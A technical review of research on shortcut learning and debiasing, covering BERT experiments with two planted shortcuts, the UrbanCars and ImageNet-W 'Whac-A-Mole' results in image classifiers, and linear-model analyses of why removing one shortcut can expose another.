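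Ravichander and colleagues say that on the hardest tasks, a model trained with confidence regularization learns neither w2 nor the task. The model's accuracy on those tasks supports their claim about the task, but their claim about w2 doesn't fit factorization, where reliance on w2 rose from 0.687 to 0.760.

### Task difficulty and the runs with one shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues used online minimum description length to measure how hard each task was. A model trains on a small part of the data and predicts the labels in the next part. Encoding those labels using the model's predictions takes fewer bits when the predictions are confident and correct. The model then trains on both parts, and the process repeats with the next one. A high total number of bits means the labels are hard to learn from the inputs.

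The totals for the number tasks were about 3,877 bits for greater number, 7,180 for the sum and 16,426 for factorization. Reliance on w2 after reweighting increased in the same order, at 0.590, 0.904 and 0.995. The factorization total is about one bit for each of its 16,417 test examples, the same as guessing would give.

The language tasks follow this pattern less well. Ravichander and colleagues say that models rely less on w2 in simpler tasks, and they count lexical inference among these. It has the lowest total of the three language tasks, at 461 bits, but its w2 scores under reweighting and product of experts are as high as those for commonsense inference. Logical inference has a total of 477 bits for 476 examples, which suggests that the model learned nothing, although BERT solved the task when trained on 20,000 examples. Here the measure seems to reflect how much a model can learn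 from a small sample, which may be a poor guide to what it can learn from the full training set.

Accuracy without shortcuts is a better guide to reliance on w2 in this experiment. On the three tasks where ordinary BERT scored below 70% without shortcuts, reliance on w2 exceeded 0.99 under both reweighting and product of experts. On the other three, it ranged from 0.590 to 0.904. With only six tasks, this is a rough pattern.

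Removing w2 as well will not help a model that can't learn t. Ravichander and colleagues tested this with datasets in which the only planted shortcut was w1, which the methods targeted. Reweighting and product of experts again brought reliance on w1 to about 0.5. The table shows accuracy on examples without w1.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
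|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7% | 95.5% | 95.2% | 79.6% |
| Sum of numbers | 85.3% | 83.2% | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| Factorization | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.9% |
| Lexical inference | 72.1% | 68.4% | 70.7% | 65.8% |
| Logical inference | 99.9% | 90.0% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3% | 51.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% |

Debiasing clearly improved accuracy only on the greater number task, where BERT could learn the rule but w1 had kept it from learning it fully. On factorization and commonsense inference, accuracy stayed near 50% with every method. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can help a model with a task it is able to learn, but cannot give it that ability. The commonsense result comes from BERT with 2,080 training examples, so it does not show that language models in general cannot resolve pronouns.

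### Label noise and the amount of data

Ravichander and colleagues varied the training data's properties only for lexical inference. They compared the three methods with filtering. They made each shortcut agree with the label 90% of the time so that filtering would remain distinct from reweighting.

They first added wrong labels at rates between 10% and 50%. As noise increased, models trained normally or with confidence regularization relied more on w1, while models trained with the other methods relied more on w2, especially with filtering. One plausible reason is that wrong labels make t harder to learn, so whatever shortcut remains is more useful by comparison.

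The experiments also used training sets of different sizes, from one sixty-fourth of the data (about 44 examples) to the full set. Reweighting and product of experts suppressed w1 better as the dataset grew. Filtering suppressed it at every size because it removed the examples that contained w1 before training. A designer with little data might therefore prefer filtering if w1 is the only concern, but the noise results suggest that filtering carries the highest risk from w2.

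### How far do the results extend?

BERT was five years old when this experiment appeared in 2023, so Ravichander and colleagues repeated the three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a model from 2021, and reported largely similar behaviour. They tested only one newer model because of the computation required. The caption of their chart for this check refers to w2, but the axis labels refer to w1, so the chart is weak evidence for the shift to w2 in particular.

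The researchers list several other limits. The datasets contain at most two planted shortcuts, while real data may contain many that interact. In the main runs, t predicts the label perfectly, whereas real datasets contain labelling errors. Pretraining may also have taught the models unplanned associations between words, although the number tasks reduce this risk. All the models were trained on labelled examples, so the results do not cover models that receive their task in a prompt.

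The token was also always the targeted shortcut and overlap always the hidden one, so the experiment can't show whether debiasing against overlap would push a model towards the token to the same degree. The experiment measures only behaviour, but a model's internal representations may still encode w1 after its output stops depending on it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) examined this possibility by probing in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*.

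### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this two-shortcut experiment on a current language model. Newer studies each cover part of the question.

The closest match to this question is an experiment with two planted behaviours instead of two shortcuts to a label. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated prompts. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples and removed it for testing. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make it a general habit. In tests, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction targeted the capitals instead, the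 model often answered in Spanish but not in capitals.

The untargeted habit therefore survived, as w2 did in BERT, but it did not grow stronger. GPT-4.1 even learned to write in capitals somewhat less strongly when Spanish was targeted, though the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did not. One likely reason for the difference from BERT is that a model can write in Spanish and in capitals at once, whereas it has to choose a single label when two shortcuts disagree.

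Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, applied a measure close to p(y′ | w) to GPT-5.1 (November 2025 version). They selected 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with very similar meanings, a third for each of the three correct labels. The model answered "entailment" for 40.7% of these pairs, and "neutral" for 44.0% of pairs with dissimilar meanings. These tendencies are much weaker than BERT's reliance on planted shortcuts. They are also harder to interpret, because similarity in real sentences may be correlated with other cues, a possibility that Ravichander and colleagues' design ruled out.

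Sun and colleagues also built test sets in which several shortcuts all point to "entailment". Claude Opus 4.7 scored 81.9% when each example contained three shortcuts and 61.1% when it contained five. GPT-5.1 fell from 70.7% to 55.8%, and letting it reason before answering raised the second figure only to 57.1%. The labels may account for part of this drop. In one example, the premise is about a constable called Alex and the hypothesis is about "he". The correct answer is "neutral" because the premise does not give Alex's gender, so a model that simply takes "he" to mean Alex will get it wrong without using word overlap or any similar cue. The other neutral examples in the five-shortcut set follow the same pattern, and they make up a third of the set.

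Sun and colleagues also tested models on SNLI pairs that combine high similarity in meaning, which favours "entailment", with low word overlap, which favours "neutral". Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored 74.3% on these pairs, compared with 73.6% and 71.5% on pairs with only one of the features. Llama 3.1 showed the same small advantage. They interpret this as two opposing biases partly cancelling out. If they are right, a method that removed only one bias would leave the other unopposed, but they did not train models to test this.

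Social stereotypes offer a broader but less controlled comparison. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods to ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, and they then measured all four. Their main score combines a preference for stereotyped sentences with the ability to recognise a sensible continuation:

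score = coherence × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

S measures how often, as a percentage, the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. S improved significantly for the targeted stereotype in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements on other stereotypes.

The score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so the second figure does not mean that bias shifted in 31.5% of cases. Three of the four methods reduced the targeted preference in fewer than half of their runs, so there was often no removed bias for another to replace. Some runs reduced one stereotype while strengthening another, and others reduced both. The methods changed the prompt, activations or weights of an already trained model, so the results provide little evidence about which features a model learns during debiased training.

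*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Razor, a debiasing method based on prior knowledge of shortcuts, performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS, a challenge set for recognising paraphrases. Razor may have targeted the wrong shortcut for this task, but a lower score alone can't identify what the model used instead. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted spurious features in 10% or 90% of the data for three common ways of fine-tuning chatbots. Performance often, but not always, fell at the higher rate. This supports the premise that newer models can still learn planted shortcuts, but the study didn't test what happens when a designer removes one of them.

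Some recent work still measures only the targeted bias. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, debiased ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model, against hypothesis cues in SNLI. Its agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, while its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 89.1%. Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right, and Mathew gives two different figures for how often it was right, 45.8% and 57.7%. Agreement of 45% could therefore mean little or no reliance on hypothesis cues, but it does not measure reliance on word overlap or any other shortcut in SNLI.

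## Does the same shift appear in image classifiers?

In image classifiers, training against one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) named this the Whac-A-Mole effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They planted two shortcuts in a set of car pictures and gave several debiasing methods labels for only one shortcut. In all eight comparisons, the debiased models lost more accuracy than models trained without debiasing when the unlabeled shortcut was misleading. They did better than those models when both shortcuts were misleading, so most of the accuracy loss moved from some images to others.

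### UrbanCars

The dataset, UrbanCars, has two classes, urban cars such as sedans and hatchbacks and country cars such as trucks and vans. Li and colleagues cut cars out of existing photographs and pasted each one onto a background, with a second object to its right. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, while country backgrounds are forest, field and desert roads. The urban objects include stop signs and parking meters, and the country objects are cows, horses and sheep.

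The training set has 8,000 images, 4,000 of each car type. The background matches the car in 95% of the images. The object also matches the car in 95%, independently of the background. Two car types, two kinds of background and two kinds of object make eight groups.

| Background | Object | Share of training images | Images per car type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | 3,610 |
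| Does not match | Matches the car | 4.75% | 190 |
| Matches the car | Does not match | 4.75% | 190 |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% | 10 |

In the 500 test images, neither shortcut predicts the car type. Worst-group accuracy would mostly reflect the groups where neither shortcut matches, so it could miss a shift from one shortcut to the other. Li and colleagues therefore report three gaps:

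background gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy when only the background does not match

object gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy when only the object does not match

joint gap = in-distribution accuracy − accuracy when neither matches

In-distribution accuracy is the average accuracy across the groups, weighted by their shares of the training data. For ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015, it was 97.6% after ordinary training. The background gap was 15.3 points, the object gap was 11.2 and the joint gap was 69.2. In the images used to measure the joint gap, both shortcuts are present and indicate the wrong car type, although Li and colleagues describe the gap as measuring performance when both are absent. The model's accuracy on these images was 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

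### Labels for only one shortcut

Li and colleagues tested group DRO, subsampling, deep feature reweighting (DFR) and domain-independent training, which fits a separate classifier for each value of a shortcut. They trained each method with labels for both shortcuts, for the background alone or for the object alone. They also used these labels to decide when to stop training, keeping the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. For ordinary training, they used the labels only to decide when to stop.

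The results are averages over six runs. A negative gap means that the model did better on those images than its in-distribution accuracy.

| Labels | Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Both | Domain-independent | 89.0% | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
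| Both | Subsampling | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Both | DFR | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| Background | Ordinary training | 97.8% | 14.6 | 11.3 | 68.5 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Background | Domain-independent | 94.7% | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Background | DFR | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Object | Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.4 | 11.0 | 68.8 |
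| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Object | Domain-independent | 94.2% | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Object | DFR | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

When debiasing used only object labels, subsampling widened the background gap from 15.4 to 60.2 points, and group DRO widened it to 31.4. When it used only background labels, the object gap widened instead. The shift therefore occurs in both directions, which Ravichander and colleagues could not show with BERT because they always targeted the token and never the overlap.

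After subsampling with object labels, the model classified about 96% of images correctly when the background matched the car and about 32% when it did not. The object made almost no difference to accuracy. Converting the accuracies to the reliance score used in the BERT experiment shows that reliance on the object fell from about 0.66 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected of a model that ignores the object. Reliance on the background rose from about 0.69 to 0.82.

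The joint gap shrank in all eight single-label comparisons, though only from 68.8 to 62.4 points with object-label subsampling. If the four combinations of matching and non-matching shortcuts counted equally, ordinarily trained models would score between 74% and 75%. Object-label subsampling would do clearly worse, at 64%. The other seven single-label models would do about as well as ordinary training or better, scoring up to 82%, so debiasing redistributed their errors without adding to them overall.

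Whether that is an improvement depends on which images the model is used on. In the training data, images with only a mismatched background are 19 times as common as images where both shortcuts mismatch. If the proportions were the same in use, the model would gain accuracy on rare images and lose it on more common ones. In-distribution accuracy, which is measured with these proportions, was lower than after ordinary training in all eight comparisons.

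All three gaps shrank for every method when it had labels for both shortcuts. But subsampling then kept only 80 of the 8,000 training images, compared with about 800 when it had labels for one shortcut, and its in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%. Domain-independent training had smaller gaps than group DRO or DFR and lost much less accuracy than subsampling.

Subsampling and DFR used the same kind of balanced subset and differed only in how much of the network they trained on it. With object labels, the background gap was 60.2 points for subsampling and 19.1 for DFR. Li and colleagues conclude that retraining only the last layer, as DFR does, is the more conservative choice. It removed less of the labelled shortcut but was less likely to greatly strengthen the unlabelled one.

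Each background or object gap is calculated from about 125 test images, so one image changes it by 0.8 points. Li and colleagues don't report the spread across their six runs. The increase in the object gap under DFR, from 11.3 to 13.6 points, amounts to about three images and could be noise. The increases for the other three methods are between 15 and 45 points, too large for a few unusual images to explain.

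### Augmentation on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues also tested augmentation, which needs no shortcut labels. One method covers the car with grey in some copies and replaces its surroundings with random noise in others. It eliminated the object gap and reduced the joint gap from 69.2 to 19.4 points. They count it as a Whac-A-Mole case because the background gap rose from 15.3 to 16.0 points, but that rise is smaller than the change a single test image would make.

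CutMix is a much clearer case. It is a general technique for improving accuracy, not for removing a particular shortcut. It pastes a rectangular patch from one image into another, then mixes their labels in proportion to the areas. On UrbanCars, it reduced the object gap from 11.2 to 4.8 points but widened the background gap to 45.0. The joint gap also grew, to 86.5, so here the overall harm increased. Li and colleagues suggest that mixing labels by area encourages a model to use whatever fills most of the picture, which is usually the background. CutMix also reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.9% to 47.4%.

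Some methods did not have this effect. Mixup, which blends whole images and their labels, reduced all three gaps slightly. Spectral decoupling, which penalises large output scores, left the background gap at 15.0 but reduced the object gap to 3.6 and the joint gap to 36.1. Several methods that infer shortcut labels narrowed one gap and widened the other.

### A watermark that signals "carton"

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images in the "carton" class have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person there. None of the carton images in the validation set has one. This may be why ResNet-50 correctly identified only 48% of those images, compared with 76% across all classes.

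Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, marked the area of the watermark. But the watermark lies on top of the carton, so the maps could not show which of the two affected the prediction. Li and colleagues therefore added a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, to every validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

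ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, an increase Li and colleagues call the carton gap. They report that overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across a selection of 19 models. Across the full list of 32 models, the average drop is about 9 points.

The drop in overall accuracy is an imperfect measure of this shortcut because a watermark can also make an object harder to see. In one version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, overall accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but the average probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. The carton gap is a more specific measure, since a watermark that only hid part of the object should make cartons harder to identify.

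The size of the effect also depended on the watermark's text. The English word "shortcut" raised ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons by 8 points, while a Korean version raised it by 34. Li and colleagues found the strongest effect with complex Chinese characters, which look most like the watermarks in the training images.

CLIP had a carton gap of 12 to 16 points even without training on ImageNet. LAION, the web collection used to train some versions of CLIP, also contains cartons with watermarks. Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a separate test set with only ten carton images. Two versions of CLIP showed no gain in carton accuracy there, though the probability they gave to "carton" rose.

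They next tested whether augmenting the data against one ImageNet shortcut would increase the model's reliance on another. Texture augmentation repaints photographs in different artistic styles, background augmentation pastes objects onto new backgrounds, and watermark augmentation adds random characters. In these tests, they retrained only the last layer of ResNet-50. In the table, the texture gap is the accuracy lost on repainted images. The background gap here is the accuracy lost when an object's background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class.

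| Augmentation | Accuracy | Loss from watermark | Carton gap | Texture gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark | 76.3% | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture | 75.9% | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background | 76.0% | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |

Texture and background augmentation each reduced the gap they targeted, but the carton gap rose from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the watermark remaining after both edits. Texture augmentation preserves the watermark's outline and sometimes makes it stand out more, and background augmentation leaves it in place because it lies over the carton.

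This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a six-point rise for cartons is only three images. Over all 50,000 images, the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark grew by 0.5 points with texture augmentation and shrank by 0.4 with background augmentation. When the whole network was trained on repainted images, the carton gap was 52 points instead of 40, a difference of six images, but the drop in accuracy over all classes shrank from 26.6 to 17.3 points. UrbanCars provides much better evidence that removing one shortcut can strengthen another. ImageNet-W's main contribution is showing that a widely used dataset contained a shortcut that earlier tests for texture and background did not cover.

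### Pretrained models

Larger pretraining datasets did not reliably reduce every shortcut. SWAG, a Meta model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, while a model with the same architecture trained only on ImageNet lost 50.4. But SWAG had a larger background gap, at 10.4 points compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only model.

These figures are for a version of SWAG with a new last layer on top of fixed features. Li and colleagues also tested a version with all its weights fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its background gap was 4.4 points, smaller than the ordinary model's. How a pretrained model is adapted can therefore matter as much as its pretraining data.

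Li and colleagues describe several of these results as amplified shortcuts. But the models differ in their training data and methods, and nobody had removed a particular shortcut from them. The results show that a model can do better on one shortcut and worse on another, but not that one change caused the other. One large version of CLIP did better than an ordinary model on all the shortcut measures, but had lower accuracy on ImageNet.

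### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues propose a method, Last Layer Ensemble, for removing several known shortcuts at once. Their concern was that a single classifier trained on all the augmentations together might learn from one in a way that interferes with another. The procedure is:

1. List the shortcuts and design an augmentation that changes each one. For UrbanCars, one augmentation swaps in a background from the other class, and another swaps in an object from the other class.
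2. Train a separate last layer for each augmentation, plus one for the original images. All the last layers use features from the same network.
3. Train another layer, the shift classifier, to recognise which augmentation an image has undergone. Its errors do not update the shared network, since that could teach the network to represent the shortcuts more clearly.
4. For a new image x, give each last layer's scores a weight based on the shift classifier's output. If d is a type of shift and z_d(x) is the set of scores from the layer trained on it, the combined scores are

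   z(x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · z_d(x)

On UrbanCars, the method had a background gap of 2.1 points, an object gap of 2.7 and a joint gap of 5.9. Its in-distribution accuracy was 96.7%, higher than that of any method using labels for both shortcuts. The method needed outlines of the car and the object in each image to make the swaps, but no shortcut labels.

When Li and colleagues froze the shared network and trained only the new layers, the gaps were 11.2, 9.0 and 43.3 points. Most of the improvement on UrbanCars therefore depended on the shared network learning different features, not just on combining the last layers.

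On ImageNet, with a frozen network, the method reduced the accuracy loss from the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points and the carton gap from 30 to 10. The texture gap fell from 69.4 to 61.0 and the background gap from 5.2 to 3.8, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. A single last layer trained on all the augmentations had a carton gap of 18 and improved less on texture and background. Keeping the separate layers but averaging them equally gave a carton gap of 36, so the shift classifier was important to the method.

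Someone still has to supply the list of shortcuts in step 1. Before anyone discovered the watermark, a careful designer might have listed texture and background for ImageNet and left the "carton" class unprotected. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify shortcuts missing from the list. They recommend finding and interpreting shortcuts first, then applying the method to them.

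They also considered deleting the watermarked images, but this would require labels or a reliable watermark detector. Many of these images come from Chinese shopping websites, so deleting them could also make the data less representative of different regions.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

UrbanCars has become a benchmark for related work. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) used three versions of it in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, a study of how to choose a small subset of a training set. They found that a subset with weaker shortcuts does not reliably produce a more robust model. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) replaces the background or removes the object while keeping the car unchanged, which tests more directly how each cue affects a prediction.

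*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a condition for when a gap widens and reports the predicted pattern in networks trained on synthetic and real images. Accuracy on individual groups could fall as a method covered more shortcuts, but worst-group accuracy did not. This is consistent with the smaller joint gaps in Li and colleagues' single-label runs. On UrbanCars, Alavi's method picked the right image edits from a ready-made library and did better than methods that use group labels. It was weaker with automatically generated edits.

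Debiasing can also fail on UrbanCars without shifting reliance from one shortcut to the other. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested methods that edit the features of a frozen CLIP model. One method, PRISM, uses a language model to suggest likely shortcuts from the class names, then suppresses the corresponding features. The table gives the lowest accuracy among the groups with each kind of mismatch.

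| Method | Background does not match | Object does not match | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 68.6% | 65.3% | 38.7% |
| PRISM, shortcuts suggested by a language model | 32.3% | 33.1% | 3.2% |
| PRISM, given the two true shortcuts | 49.2% | 45.2% | 17.7% |

Mertia and colleagues call this a Whac-A-Mole failure. They found that the directions representing the two shortcuts in CLIP's features overlap, and argue that removing one leaves part of the other behind. But accuracy fell for both kinds of mismatch, even when PRISM received the correct names. They also suggest that suppressing these features removes information needed to recognise the car, which is a better explanation. So naming every shortcut is not enough if the method damages the task feature when it removes them.

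## Why does removing one shortcut expose another?

Two shortcuts usually predict the same label, but they disagree on some examples. When the first is right and the second is wrong, the first can keep a model from following the second. Removing the first shortcut can therefore cause new errors, even if the model gives the second the same weight as before. Training may also cause the model to learn the second shortcut more strongly. Accuracy would drop similarly in both cases, so they are easy to confuse.

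### A model that adds up its features

Alavi analyses the first explanation with a linear model that has one task feature and several shortcuts. The two labels are equally common, and each feature points to one of them on every example. A feature points to the correct label with probability u, which can differ between features. Given the label, the features are independent.

Under these assumptions, a feature with u = 0.9 multiplies the odds of the label it points to by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each feature adds a fixed amount to the score of its label. Alavi calls this amount the feature's salience:

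s = log(u / (1 − u))

With unlimited data, logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, learns exactly these saliences.

In this model, a designer covers a shortcut by editing every training example to make the shortcut's value random. This sets its u to 0.5, so its salience becomes zero. The other saliences don't change, because each depends only on its own feature's u. Reweighting had the same effect in the earlier worked example.

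The groups in this analysis differ in which shortcuts mislead, and the task feature is right in all of them. A group's score is:

score = s(task feature) + sum of s for uncovered shortcuts that are right − sum of s for uncovered shortcuts that mislead

The model classifies the group correctly if the score is above zero.

Suppose the task feature t is right 80% of the time, w1 95% and w2 90%. Their saliences are 1.386, 2.944 and 2.197. The table gives each group's score.

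| Shortcuts that mislead | Nothing removed | w1 removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.527 | 3.583 | 1.386 |
| w1 only | 0.639 | 3.583 | 1.386 |
| w2 only | 2.133 | −0.811 | 1.386 |
| Both | −3.755 | −0.811 | 1.386 |

When only w2 misleads, the ordinary model is right because t and w1 together outweigh w2. Removing w1 lowers the score to 1.386 − 2.197 = −0.811, which makes the model wrong even though the salience of w2 stays at 2.197. In the worst group, where both shortcuts mislead, removing w1 raises the score from −3.755 to −0.811. The model still gets that group wrong, but by a smaller margin.

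Before w1 is removed, the model predicts whichever label at least two of the three features (w1, w2 and t) point to. Afterwards, it always predicts the label that w2 points to, because w2 outweighs t. Its reliance score for w2 therefore rises even though the weight of w2 stays the same. The same may have happened with BERT.

### When does a group get worse?

Removing a shortcut j lowers the score of every group in which j was right by s(j). The model goes from right to wrong on such a group exactly when

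0 < score before removal ≤ s(j)

A score of zero counts as an error. With two shortcuts, removing w1 therefore causes a new error only if w2 is at least as strong as t alone but weaker than t and w1 combined. If w2 is weaker than t, the model is still right without w1, and if w2 is at least as strong as t and w1 combined, the model was already wrong.

This rule helps explain the BERT results. On the three tasks that BERT learned poorly, t had little or no salience, so even a weak w2 could decide the answer once w1 was gone. On logical inference, the reweighted model was almost always right without shortcuts but usually followed w2 when w2 was present. In the linear model, t needs only positive salience to decide an example without shortcuts, but t must outweigh w2 when w2 misleads. BERT is not linear, so this is an analogy.

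The rule also implies that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy. The worst group is always one in which every uncovered shortcut misleads, and its score is

worst score = s(task feature) − sum of s for all uncovered shortcuts

Covering another shortcut removes one of the subtracted terms. The model can do worse on other groups at the same time, as it did on the group with a misleading w2 in the example.

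Removing only some shortcuts is enough when the task feature outweighs the remaining ones combined. Suppose t is right 95% of the time instead of 80%, so its salience is 2.944. With nothing removed, the worst group score is 2.944 − 2.944 − 2.197 = −2.197. Removing w1 raises it to 0.747, and the model then classifies every group correctly because all scores are above zero. The score of the group where only w2 misleads still falls, from 3.691 to 0.747.

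Removing w2 instead would leave t and w1 tied, which counts as an error. Alavi shows that the smallest sufficient set always consists of the shortcuts with the largest saliences. But a designer who doesn't know about w2 can't calculate the sum of the uncovered saliences, and so can't use the condition to show that a real model is safe from hidden biases.

Uneven classes make the condition stricter. If one label makes up only 21% of the examples, the model starts with a score of log(0.21/0.79) = −1.325 for that label, which would almost cancel a task feature that is right 80% of the time.

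The rule also assumes that the designer edits every training example. If the designer randomises w1 in only half of them, w1 is still right in 72.5% of the training data and keeps a salience of 0.969. In the first example, the group where only w2 misleads would then score 0.158 and stay correct, and the worst group would score −1.780. Incomplete removal can therefore hide the harm to one group and help the worst group less than full removal would.

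### Can training strengthen the second shortcut?

In Alavi's model, unlimited data determine the weight of every feature. With less data, many sets of weights may fit equally well, and removing a shortcut can change which set training selects. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) analysed this in linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. It assumed that training selects the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training data perfectly, as gradient descent tends to do.

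In their example, the correct answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, where the z values are task features. The two spurious features are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0, so s₁ and s₂ both equal 1 and the answer is 2.

Any weights on z₁, s₁ and s₂ that add up to 2 fit this example. The sum of their squares is smallest when each weight is 2/3. If a designer removes s₂, the other two weights must still add up to 2, so the weights on z₁ and s₁ each rise from 2/3 to 1.

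More generally, the weight on the first spurious feature is

w₁ = (a − w₂b) / (1 + c)

Here, a measures how closely s₁ matches the answer in the training data, b measures how much s₁ overlaps with s₂, and c measures the size of s₁. In the example, a is 2, and b and c are both 1. Removing s₂ eliminates the w₂b term, which had reduced w₁ because the two features overlapped.

This change helps on some data and hurts on other data. Because s₁ contains −3z₂, the model's effective weight on z₂ moves from −2 before the removal to −3 afterwards, further from its true weight of 2, so predictions get worse where z₂ varies. The effective weight on z₃ moves from −2 to 0, closer to its true weight of 2, so predictions improve where z₃ varies.

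A larger weight does not always change a classifier's decisions. In Khani and Liang's example, the weight on z₁ also rises from 2/3 to 1, so s₁ is no stronger relative to z₁ than before. Alavi found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on data where every uncovered feature is always right. With the length of the weight vector fixed at 1, covering one of three shortcuts raised the weight on the second from 0.467 to 0.548. The formula behind those figures implies that the task feature's weight rose by the same factor, from 0.583 to 0.685. The classifier became wrong on the group where the other two shortcuts mislead, but only because the first shortcut no longer offset them.

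Khani and Liang also tested their prediction on CelebA, training a small neural network to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick. They compared a model that could use both hair colour and earrings as spurious features with one that could use only earrings. They measured worst-case accuracy by taking the model's worst result for each photograph over changes to the earring feature. When hair colour was removed, the gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy grew from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Accuracy on people who wore earrings but no lipstick fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

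These changes are small, although the figures are averages over 50 runs. The model may give more weight to earrings, or hair colour may no longer offset their effect.

### Simplicity bias

A neural network may ignore a useful feature when a simpler one is available, a tendency known as simplicity bias. Removing the simpler feature could then cause the network to start using the one it had ignored. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied this bias with artificial data in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the two labels using that feature alone.

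The networks relied entirely on the simplest feature. Shuffling that feature's values reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all the other features at once had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature from the data, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy.

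They found the same preference in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

A feature's accuracy does not fully determine whether a network uses it. In another of their datasets, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature, although they could learn the complex ones when the simple one was absent. The formula log(u/(1 − u)) would have given the complex features far more weight. That formula describes what an ideal linear classifier learns from independent features, so it can be a poor guide to what a deep network learns.

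Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a separate linear classifier, called a decoder, to recover colour, shape or texture from an image network's internal activations. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly but was much less accurate on shape. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than in an untrained network. A network could therefore represent a hidden shortcut only weakly until a designer removes an easier one.

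The amount of training data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compressing the labels. The compressed length is the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. A complex feature is worth learning only if it saves more bits in corrections than it adds to the model's description. On a partly synthetic benchmark, networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

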